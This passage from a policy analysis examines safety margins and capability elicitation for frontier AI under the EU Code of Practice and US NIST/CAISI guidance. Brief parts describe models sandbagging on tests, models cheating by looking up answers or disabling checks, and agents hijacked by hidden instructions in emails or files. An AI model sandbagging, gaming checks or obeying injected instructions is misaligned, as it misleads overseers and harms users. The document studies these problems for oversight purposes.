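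For biological and chemical weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers took precautions without proof that the models had crossed a threshold, so comparing new models to them makes the tier somewhat cautious. The comparison is also easy to apply, but it carries over any under-elicitation in the original tests.

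The template leaves blanks for a company's timeline forecasts, which are the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the next tier. It also proposes a lighter round of tests whenever effective compute doubles, compared with every fourfold increase in Anthropic's first policy. In November 2025, METR updated the template to add the six-month reassessment and wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a developer that only filled in the blanks would have a weak claim to meet it.

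Anthropic and OpenAI handle their legal duties in separate compliance documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Neither company's main safety policy gives a numerical margin, so people who read only those policies would not learn that both companies had signed up to a rule on margins.

xAI, Microsoft and Google mention a margin or buffer in their public frameworks or reports, but none of them gives its size. Google's statement, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, is the most useful because it is tied to a decision about a particular model.

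Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, and Model Reports with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The public is entitled only to summaries of these documents, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company may therefore have given the AI Office a precise margin that nobody else can check.

### Can the AI Office enforce an "appropriate" margin?

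The science strongly supports an open standard. The elicitation gap has ranged from almost nothing on some software tests to 95 points on a hacking test, so a single margin in the Code would have been too wide for some tests and too narrow to be useful for others. It would also have gone out of date. Companies could have gamed a fixed margin too, and the drafters had removed performance indicators from several measures for that reason. If the Code had required a margin of 10 points, for example, a company could have met it by choosing a test on which its model scored low.

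An open standard can also become stricter without being amended. If three developers start calculating their margins from past errors, a fourth that relies on a general impression will find it harder to call its method state of the art. A fixed number would give the leading developers no reason to do better.

The objection is that a company can call almost any margin appropriate, and the AI Office would have to show that it isn't. The company knows its model far better than the Office does and has many more staff. When enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If a thorough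 round of tests costs a few million dollars, as METR estimated, the AI Office can probably repeat only a few companies' tests itself.

The objection is only partly right, because the AI Office can check much of the standard without measuring anything. It can see whether a Model Report includes a margin, whether the company considered under-elicitation and its own past errors, and whether the company listed conditions that would invalidate its argument. A report without these would fall short of the Code however safe the model was. The AI Office can now demand information and back its demands with fines, so a company would be unwise to leave them out.

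The margin's width is much harder to enforce. Suppose a company reports a score of 40, a threshold of 60 and a margin of 5 points. The AI Office may suspect that 5 points is too narrow, but it needs evidence of the true gap, which it could get by using its power to test the model. If its evaluators scored 52 with a better scaffold, they would show that the margin should have been more than twice as wide. Under the open standard, a company that had described its margin only as "conservative" would be in a better position, because the same result would prove very little against it. The score of 52 is still below the threshold, and nobody could say which promise the company had broken.

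The AI Office could remove much of this advantage without setting a universal number. It could bring back the rule from the third draft and ask signatories to state the margin as a number wherever the test has a numerical threshold, along with the calculation behind it. Companies would still choose how wide the margin is. They should be able to do this, since a company that compares a score with a threshold already has both figures it needs. The change would not have to wait for a new Code, because the drafters recommended regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years, and wanted the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime.

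## The EU Code's demand for state-of-the-art elicitation

A safety margin measured from a badly elicited score will be wrong even if the company's arithmetic is correct. The Code therefore has separate rules for the tests, mostly in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's safety chapter. Measure 4.1 lets signatories choose any "appropriate" margin, but Appendix 3.2 requires their elicitation to be at least state of the art.

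### What the testers must do

Signatories must use techniques that minimise under-elicitation and model deception such as sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 suggests the usual methods, such as more test-time compute, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It also requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the company expects people to use it.

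The Code's glossary defines elicitation as technical work that allows an accurate measurement of the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained". The standard is what the model could do, so a company can't defend a low score by showing that its testers followed their normal procedure. But the word "likely" limits the duty, and testers can't reasonably be expected to use techniques that nobody has invented. In the inequality *M* + *G* + *U* < *T*, the elicitation required by Appendix 3.2 brings the measured capability *M* closer to what the model can do now, while the safety margin has to cover the later gain *G*. A company can't make up for poor testing with a wide margin, and it still needs the margin if it tests well.

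To detect sandbagging, testers can use methods the glossary suggests for making results valid, such as reading transcripts and rerunning tests under different conditions. If a model solves 60% of tasks in a realistic setting but only 40% when the same tasks are obviously part of a test, testers have reason to distrust the lower score.

The rule on misuse is stricter than Google's policy of assessing the systems that people will "likely" build. If a company's risk scenarios include a determined attacker with a custom scaffold, its testers must do as well as that attacker could. But each company writes its own scenarios, so it has a lot of control over whom its testers have to match. A scenario about a lone novice requires much less fine-tuning skill of testers than one about a criminal group that has stolen the weights.

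The Code describes a typical outside attacker only in its security rules, as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company that protects a model's weights against such a group should also test the model as if the group had stolen them.

### A simple agent in the test and a better one outside

Suppose a developer's risk tier for hacking begins when a model can solve 45% of a set of tasks. The developer's testers use a simple agent that lets the model run commands, and the model solves 30%. Customers use an agent that also makes plans, keeps notes and retries failed steps, which raises the model's score to 50%. The developer thinks it has a 15-point margin, but the model is already 5 points past the start of the tier.

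Whether the developer has breached Appendix 3.2 depends on who built the better agent and what the developer knew about it.

| The better agent | Does the simple test breach Appendix 3.2? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own product, planned or considered for this model | Yes, because testers must match planned uses |
| A customer's product that the developer knows already runs on similar models | Yes, unless the developer can exclude a similar use of the new model |
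| A tool that the attackers in the risk scenarios could build | Yes, because testers must match misuse actors |
| A private system unknown to the developer | Not under the rule on expected use, but possibly under the general duty if its techniques were already public |
| A system that depends on techniques invented after the test | No, but the developer may have to update its Model Report |

In the ordinary case, where the customer product is known, the test breaches the duty to match the expected use context. The developer doesn't have to obtain the customer's agent, because the Code accepts "equivalent scaffolding". The developer could show equivalence by running both agents on harmless tasks and comparing their scores. A 20-point margin would have led the developer to treat the model as having reached the tier, but the test would still have breached Appendix 3.2.

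"Similar models" can include competitors' models. XBOW ran its hacking system on Anthropic and Google models before trying GPT-5 in it. A developer in OpenAI's position would therefore have to match such a system if it knew about the system and could not rule out customers using the new model in the same way.

The condition that the developer must know about a product could reward developers for not finding out. Measure 3.5 reduces this problem by requiring developers to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback or following software repositories and public forums. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office explained to signatories how analysing the use of released models can support this monitoring. A developer that monitors well will learn which agents its customers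 prefer, and will then have to match them in its next tests.

### Staff, access and time

Appendix 3.4 sets out the resources that testers must have, because a developer could adopt the right standard and still give them too few.

Testers need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Without it, refusals can hide an ability, as they may have done on one of OpenAI's laboratory tests of GPT-6 Astra. Where appropriate, testers must also have access to the model's internal activations and its reasoning, which could help them notice if it is holding back.

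The company must provide engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Signatories therefore commit to part of METR's 2024 advice on reading failed transcripts. The computing budget must allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code doesn't specify a number of tokens, but no model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million. A 10 million token cap on a test of similar length would therefore be hard to defend.

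The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and test methods. Three testers working eight hours a day would have 480 hours in that time. In Petrov and Volkov's hacking contest, one successful entrant spent about 500 hours on an agent and another only 17. Twenty days therefore looks reasonable for a familiar hacking test, but the same period also has to cover designing or adapting the test, fixing it and analysing the results. A new study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory could easily take longer.

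The 20 days are an example, not a strict minimum. A company that allowed ten days could argue that its test was simple or that its staff had run it many times before. That argument would be much weaker for a new test in biology.

The testers must also combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code's indicative qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, or three years of work in the field. Both matter for elicitation because testers need to recognise a useful answer about virology, for example, and notice when the scaffold has truncated the question. A programmer or virologist working alone may miss one of these.

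### When no outside evaluator is available

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with adequate access, time and resources. They can catch mistakes that a company's own staff would repeat, such as using a faulty scaffold in every test.

A company can go without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then explain in its Model Report why it had no external evaluator, and account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

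Suppose the threshold is 60 and the company's testers measure 38. The company adds 10 points for later gains and 8 for uncertainty (*U*). The total is 56, so the model passes. On earlier models, outside evaluators got scores averaging 5 points higher than the company's own. If nobody from outside tests this model, the company should add those 5 points to *U*, which raises the total to 61, and the model fails. The Code doesn't prescribe this calculation, and another company might add only one point, but the rule is sensible because it counts a missing check against the model.

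It should also be getting harder for developers to claim that no qualified evaluator exists. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed the subject with the AI Office in July 2026. The Office chose participants partly for their experience testing such models, and it is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Some of these organisations may lack expertise in a particular risk or have no staff available when needed, but a developer would need to show that it had asked them.

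The AI Office is also considering a closer form of outside testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. This could help a lot with under-elicitation, because an evaluator inside the company could see which techniques its engineers use to get the best results from a model and whether the safety testers use them too.

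### What the AI Office learns about the tests

Under Measure 7.3, a Model Report must describe how the company elicited the model and what access and resources the testers had. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

The AI Office can use this comparison to decide what to examine. Suppose a helpful-only model gives useful answers to 80% of dangerous questions, while the public version answers 2%. The case for release depends almost entirely on the safeguards. If the helpful-only model answers only 5%, the case depends much more on whether the testers tried hard enough.

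The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a bug ruined 30% of the runs, at least one of the five samples would have about an 83% chance of containing it, though someone at the AI Office would still have to read the samples and recognise the fault. If the bug affected only 5% of the runs, the chance would fall to about 23%. The Office can ask for more samples, and with 100 the chance of including that rarer bug would be above 99%.

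The AI Office may not receive a company's description of its elicitation until after the model is released. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days. It must immediately provide an interim report with details of its safety margins, but this doesn't have to include the description of elicitation. Until the full report arrives, the Office could therefore know how wide a margin the company claims without knowing how it obtained the score.

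### Where the full standard does not apply

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute. Measure 1.2 exempts these tests from Appendix 3. The exemption is practical because a company can't spend 20 business days on every intermediate version of a model.

A company can still miss a dangerous model under the exemption, because the lighter tests help decide whether it does a full assessment. In the example of the two agents, a light test with the simple agent would show 30%, and the company might not test further. A company can guard against this by setting a low score as the trigger for a full assessment, as Meta does with its easy hacking puzzles. The Code requires companies to justify when they run the lighter tests, but it doesn't require them to estimate how much those tests miss.

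The Code requires a full assessment before release but sets no fixed point for one during development. A model that a company uses only internally could therefore receive only lighter tests, unless those tests or an incident lead the company to look more closely. This matters for the most capable models. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it found that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability.

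Appendix 2.2 relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. The company can then skip external evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

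In return, the company must keep a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. The drafters removed this phrase from the general rule on margins but kept it here. Suppose the reference model solves 50% of 400 independent tasks, and the new model attempts another 400 of equal difficulty. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better, the company would need it to score about 6 points lower, at 44% or less.

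That calculation covers only sampling error. Two models with the same score can also have different elicitation gaps, as GPT-5 and o3 seem to have had in hacking. The benchmarks used for the comparison must meet the Code's standard for model evaluations, which helps. But the company can use a reference model it released before the Code was published in July 2025, so that model may never have had a full assessment under the Code. If the reference model later proves unsuitable, the company has six months to find another or fully assess the newer model.

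### What developers have disclosed

Companies were already doing some of this work before the Code took effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper did not assess legal compliance, and a passage about elicitation doesn't show that the company did it well. The findings suggest that the drafters built largely on existing practice.

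The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review assessed one model from each of eight developers against Appendix 3.2. The table gives examples for the three developers that had disclosed elicitation methods.

| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 5 in virology | 12 in hacking | 10 to 50 in hacking |
| Scaffolding | Hacking | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, AI research and deceptive alignment |
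| Prompt engineering | Weapons, with prompts revised after failures | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and hacking |
| Helpful-only version | Weapons | Used, but tests not specified | None listed |

The Institute also lists two ways Google DeepMind divided about 32 hours in its AI research tests: 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Trying both is good practice, because models do better on some tasks with several fresh starts and on others with one long attempt.

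These entries show that the three leading developers used several of the methods in Appendix 3.2, but not that they met its minimums. For example, knowing that OpenAI used scaffolding doesn't tell a reader whether it was as good as what customers or attackers had. Companies have to report these details to the AI Office but not to the public, so their absence from public documents doesn't prove a breach. xAI signed the safety chapter, but it released Grok 4, the model in the comparison, before the legal duties began.

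Some 2026 documents address the risks in Appendix 3.2 more directly. For example, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on elicitation, and OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a correction for refusals.

The Astra card honestly warns that its scores are lower bounds, but Appendix 3.2 tells companies to use most of the methods the card lists for eliciting higher scores, such as longer runs. A signatory that expects longer runs to raise a score should normally run the test for longer. The warning is enough only for gains that state-of-the-art testing could not find.

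### Who decides what counts as state of the art

The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. It defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors use it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the law behind the Code, also requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The requirement applies even to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Requiring both is awkward for elicitation, because a standard protocol stays fixed for a while and the best techniques can change within weeks.

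Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle disagreements about what the state of the art is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which presents a memo written with an Oxford research group, argues that developers shouldn't decide this alone. Under its proposal, anyone could suggest a better method, and the AI Office would judge it with help from independent scientists. The method would have to be available to developers, proportionate to the risk and open to outside verification.

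AISI's large token budgets for hacking tests look like a strong candidate for state-of-the-art elicitation. Any major developer can raise its own budget, and an attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average. Other testers can repeat the experiment. If the AI Office accepted the method as state of the art, a hacking test capped at 2.5 million tokens would fall short of the Code's standard even if the whole industry used that cap.

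Secret techniques are a harder case. If one developer has a private fine-tuning method that gets much more out of a model than any published method, it would be unfair to expect competitors who don't know about it to use it. But the developer that has it could hardly claim to be minimising under-elicitation if its safety testers used only the weaker public methods.

The Future Society also recommends a register of state-of-the-art measures. The register would probably lag behind the best work, since outsiders have beaten published scores within days or weeks and an official review is likely to take longer. It would be more useful as a list of minimum requirements for testers. The AI Office could start from the guidance on elicitation experiments already published by NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies.

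Developers still make most of these choices. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that deciding when to stop testing, or what counts as a conclusive result, is a judgement about safety and not just a technical detail. The article proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

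Martino Lena also argues that nobody compels developers to disclose these choices as decisions, which is only partly true of signatories. Under Measure 10.1, they must keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for treating a method as state of the art, and give this information to the AI Office on request. The public has no right to this information, so the proposed taxonomy would still be useful.

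The AI Office is in the best position to settle the question, because it receives every signatory's account of how it elicited its models. If one company reports a budget of 50 million tokens and another reports 2 million for a similar test, the Office can ask the second to justify the difference, even if it doesn't know the best possible method. According to Mätzler, the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

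## What US government guidance expects

Unlike the EU Code, no US federal rule sets a minimum level of elicitation or calls for developers to keep a safety margin. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, writes guidance on testing and tests models itself. California also has a law on frontier AI, and a similar one in New York takes effect in January 2027.

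### Two drafts on misuse

NIST deals with under-elicitation most directly in AI 800-1, its guidance on the deliberate misuse of AI models. NIST published a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and a second draft under the same title (2025). *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and the guidance remains a draft. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the guidance's legal bases, in the month the second draft came out.

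Both drafts set seven objectives and suggest practices for meeting them. A developer may use other practices if it can explain why they work at least as well. The drafts differ in several ways that matter for safety margins.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Test systems "reasonably optimized for performance" | "Maximize model performance" |
| If attackers could try harder than testers | "Explicitly account for the uncertainty" | "Account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results" |
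| Period that safeguard tests cover | The developer defines it | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | One for each threat | No separate practice, only the developer's general "risk tolerances" |
| Margin of safety | Between the estimated risk and the developer's "risk tolerance" | Between the estimated risk and the "anticipated real-world risk" |

The second draft has the stricter elicitation standard. Testers can never fully maximise a model's performance, because they could always spend another week on it. NIST also asks them to correct for stopping early. If they had two weeks and the likely attacker has six months, they should allow for the attacker getting better performance than they did. NIST doesn't explain how to calculate the correction, but one way is Microsoft's rule of extrapolating a result to the attacker's resources.

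NIST suggests a different correction for red teams, the testers who try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. A developer can make their task easier than a real attacker's, for example by giving them more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. If they still fail, the developer has better evidence that a real attacker would fail too. This builds a margin into the test, so the developer doesn't have to estimate one afterwards.

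In the second draft, NIST dropped a useful rule about time. In 2024, it had asked developers to define how long their red-team results were meant to apply, and to assume that attackers would learn whatever became public in that period. Without a defined period, a developer can't say how large a later gain its margin has to cover. In the second draft, NIST asks developers to consider what information about getting around safeguards may become public, but doesn't ask them to define a period.

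### What NIST means by a margin of safety

In the first draft, NIST recommends that developers "consider leaving a margin of safety" between the estimated risk at release and the most risk they would tolerate. This margin corresponds to *T* − *M*, the distance between the threshold and the measured result, except that NIST measures it in risk instead of capability.

The second draft instead defines the margin as a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk that the developer expects in the real world. This buffer is the expected error in the estimate, or *G* + *U*. The two definitions lead to the same decision if the developer compares the corrected estimate with a threshold, as in *M* + *G* + *U* < *T*.

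In the second draft, NIST dropped the practice of setting a risk threshold for each threat, so a developer could estimate its error carefully and still have no fixed limit to compare the corrected estimate with. NIST asks developers only to document that the risk was within their own tolerances.

Both drafts give the same reasons for leaving a margin. After a model's release, attackers may learn new ways to misuse or augment it, and new ways around its safeguards. NIST suggests a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Neither draft gives a number or a formula, and NIST doesn't include the margin's size among the records it suggests developers keep. Since developers need only "consider" leaving a margin, a company could follow either draft without having one.

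### Forecasts before and after training

NIST asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before they build it by estimating how it will differ from similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models. Developers should also assess how uncertain the forecast is. If the model might turn out to need stronger safeguards, NIST suggests testing it more often during development and planning for more safeguards.

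Suppose a developer expects its next model to score 50 on a dangerous-capability test, give or take 15 points, and the threshold is 60. The range includes the threshold, so the developer should start preparing before it has any results. NIST also suggests that developers keep a record of how their past risk predictions compared with what happened. This resembles the EU Code's "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and would give developers data for estimating *U*.

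These forecasts concern a model that doesn't exist yet. NIST covers later gains in a finished model's performance in two appendices to the second draft, one on chemical and biological weapons and one on hacking. In the hacking appendix, it suggests that developers form "evidence-based hypotheses about the magnitude of potential post-release performance gains" and include them in their assessment of the model. They may use a larger estimate if the model differs so much from earlier ones that existing scaffolds may not suit it.

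That advice on unfamiliar models is more specific than anything in Measure 4.1 of the EU Code. Suppose the threshold is 50, a new model scores 38, and outsiders raised the scores of the developer's earlier models by an average of 8 points. The expected score is then 46, below the threshold. If the new model reasons in a way that no existing scaffold was designed for, the developer might allow 14 points instead, which would bring the total to 52, above the threshold. This rule would have been useful when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

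NIST acknowledges that the size of the allowance is a guess. It writes that evaluators can't realistically reproduce what thousands of attackers and defenders will do with a model after its release, and that better methods for estimating the effect are needed.

In the biology appendix, NIST recommends considering forecasts of how performance may improve as tools and scaffolds get better. For uplift studies, it advises giving participants time to learn how to prompt the model and, in laboratory studies, several attempts at each task, because people often improve a lot after their first failures. NIST also suggests paying attention to the best performers, since a few people who gain a great deal from the model may be dangerous even if the average gain is small. It advises developers to err on the side of caution when tests give conflicting results.

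### Whose resources must the testers match?

The EU Code leaves each company to describe the attackers its testers must match. NIST offers three sample attacker profiles for biological and chemical weapons: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. NIST suggests rating each attacker's ability to build tools for the model, fine-tune it on private data, steal its weights and get around its safeguards.

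NIST also expects government agencies to help with these profiles, because agencies have information about real attackers that companies lack. A developer that used the government's profiles would have less freedom to assume a weak attacker and then declare its testing sufficient. The profiles may be the most valuable thing the US government can contribute to elicitation, but companies don't have to request or use them.

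The hacking appendix also has a method for turning a capability into a risk, which shows why a margin in test points can mislead. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 25% more of them. NIST warns that real effects are unlikely to be so neat. If better scaffolding let the same model automate 40% of the work, the same arithmetic would give about 67% more attacks. Doubling the automated share would therefore multiply the added risk by about 2.7. A developer that thinks in terms of risk, as NIST recommends, would need a wider margin here than one that looks only at the test score.

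NIST suggests that developers who plan to publish a model's weights first offer the model through an online service. This gives outsiders time to find better ways of using the model while the developer can still withdraw it. Their results would replace part of the guess about *G* with evidence, though users of an online service usually can't fine-tune a model as freely as people who hold the weights.

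### Benchmark tests and the purpose of elicitation

NIST's newer guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software can run and grade. CAISI released a draft in January 2026, and comments closed on 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is for the technical staff of companies that build, use or independently test AI systems. The international network of government testers was still citing the January draft in July. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of tests. In August, NIST (2026) opened comments on a separate evaluation framework, AI 200-2.

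AI 800-2 calls elicitation "performance optimization". It is one of four principles for designing a test, along with comparability, similarity to real use, and cost control. These principles can conflict, and the right balance depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose models A and B get the same prompt and tools, and A scores 40 while B scores 35. After testers tune the setup for each model separately, A scores 45 and B scores 60. A business that will use the original prompt and tools should choose A. Someone concerned about misuse should worry more about B, because an attacker will tune the setup too.

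The draft recognises this difference. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft allows high-stakes risk assessments to focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. But an evaluator who wants only a fair comparison can reasonably choose a standard setup with little elicitation. A low score from such a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, even if the evaluator followed the guidance.

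Cost control can also work against safety testing. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises CAISI's concern that higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. This concern is sensible when a buyer compares two products at different prices, but a safety tester wants the higher score, as long as an attacker could afford to get it.

Under the draft, evaluators should report the settings they used, the uncertainty in their results, and individual results as well as averages. The draft also encourages them to release transcripts and warns them not to claim more than the test supports. Following this guidance would fix much of the problem that Gringras and Salahshoor found in academic papers. A developer could also use this information to estimate how much an outsider might improve on the test results.

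AI 800-2 has no rule on safety margins. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A developer would apply a margin afterwards, when deciding whether the result is low enough to release the model, and the draft does not cover that decision.

### What the Princeton researchers wanted changed

In their comment, researchers at Princeton University criticised the draft for focusing on what a model can do and neglecting how reliably it does it. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Agents also failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

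They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted evaluators to vary the prompt wording and test environment, and to report worst-case results.

Their main concern was with agents that fail their users, which is almost the opposite of under-elicitation. A company can't rely on an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, but an attacker who can check each result might accept one, since ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Still, testing for reliability and testing for safety require much the same data. If a model fails with one wording and succeeds with another, the results show that it is unreliable and that a safety test using only the first wording would have missed the ability.

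### Why better statistics don't solve the problem

NIST has also published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report on analysing benchmark results. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, their method can often estimate this uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

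These statistics deal with sampling error and can't correct under-elicitation, because a poor setup can lower a model's scores on all the questions together.

### The international guide

The most detailed government advice on elicitation is a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide is for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests. CAISI hosted network members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) says the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including the AI 800-2 draft.

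The guide separates two kinds of comparability that AI 800-2 treats together: obtaining models' answers in the same way and grading them in the same way. Testers should always use the same grading rules. But a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another, so a tester who wants to know what a model is capable of should adapt the prompt to that model.

Under the guide, testers should treat elicitation as an experiment and divide the benchmark's tasks into three separate sets. They explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, use 70–80% of the tasks to improve prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. If they tuned the prompt on the tasks used for the final score, the score might rise only because the prompt fitted those tasks.

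Splitting the tasks this way reduces the risk of weak elicitation and overfitting, but it makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. Suppose testers keep 22 of a test's 100 tasks for the final score. If the model solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 71%, roughly twice as wide as the interval of about 40% to 60% they would get with all 100 tasks. The guide describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. A developer with a small benchmark should either write more tasks or allow for the wider interval in its safety margin.

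Testers should record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and why they chose the final one. The AI Office or any other reviewer could then see whether a score levelled off after 50 attempts to improve it or whether the testers stopped after two. Testers should also report the model's reasoning effort, the number of attempts per task, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

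A faulty setup can also lower a model's score, even if the prompts are excellent. Different companies may run the same model with different limits on how much text it can handle, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The guide recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This catches many errors, but if the developer also under-elicited the model, the two scores may agree and both be too low.

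The guide contains no safety margin and doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, which is a large gap for safety testing because the biggest gains from scaffolding and token budgets have come from agents doing hacking tasks. Much of the guide's advice still applies to agents, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol for the rest. The network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice. The answer will determine how many independent evaluators can meet the standard, because they often have little money.

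### How CAISI tests models

CAISI and its predecessor have found in their own tests that elicitation matters. In pilot studies with the UK's institute, which NIST cites in the biology appendix, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run Python code and use specialised biology software. Testing the models with questions alone would have underestimated their abilities.

The two institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release in late 2024. They warned that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have changed the scope of their findings. Government testers can therefore leave an elicitation gap too, so a developer shouldn't treat a low score from them as an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

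In a January 2025 study of agent hijacking, the US institute tested whether hidden instructions in emails or files could make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet do something harmful. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After red-teamers designed new attacks for this model, the strongest worked 81% of the time. Separately, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. These figures measure the agent's resistance to attack, not its capability, but in both kinds of testing, using a published method without adapting it to the model can make the model look much safer than it is.

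CAISI's broader comparisons of general capabilities can show which model is ahead without establishing how far any model is from a dangerous threshold. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. For AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three public benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual knowledge. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists automated tests of general capabilities, such as software skills, as part of CAISI's work.

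CAISI has also studied the opposite error, in which a score is too high because the model cheated. For example, a model may look up the answers online or disable the checks that its program is supposed to pass. The international guide recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it. This is a difficult choice for a hacking test, because a real attacker's model would have internet access. A tester could instead allow access and read the transcripts for cheating, which takes more work but keeps the test closer to a real attack.

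### What the law requires

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis describes the result as licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July.

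Thirty days contain about 21 working days, roughly what the EU Code considers appropriate for most tests. That could be enough for a useful hacking test if the government also received a version of the model without safeguards and had a large computing budget. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell what access the testers get, what thresholds they use or whether they keep a safety margin.

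California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

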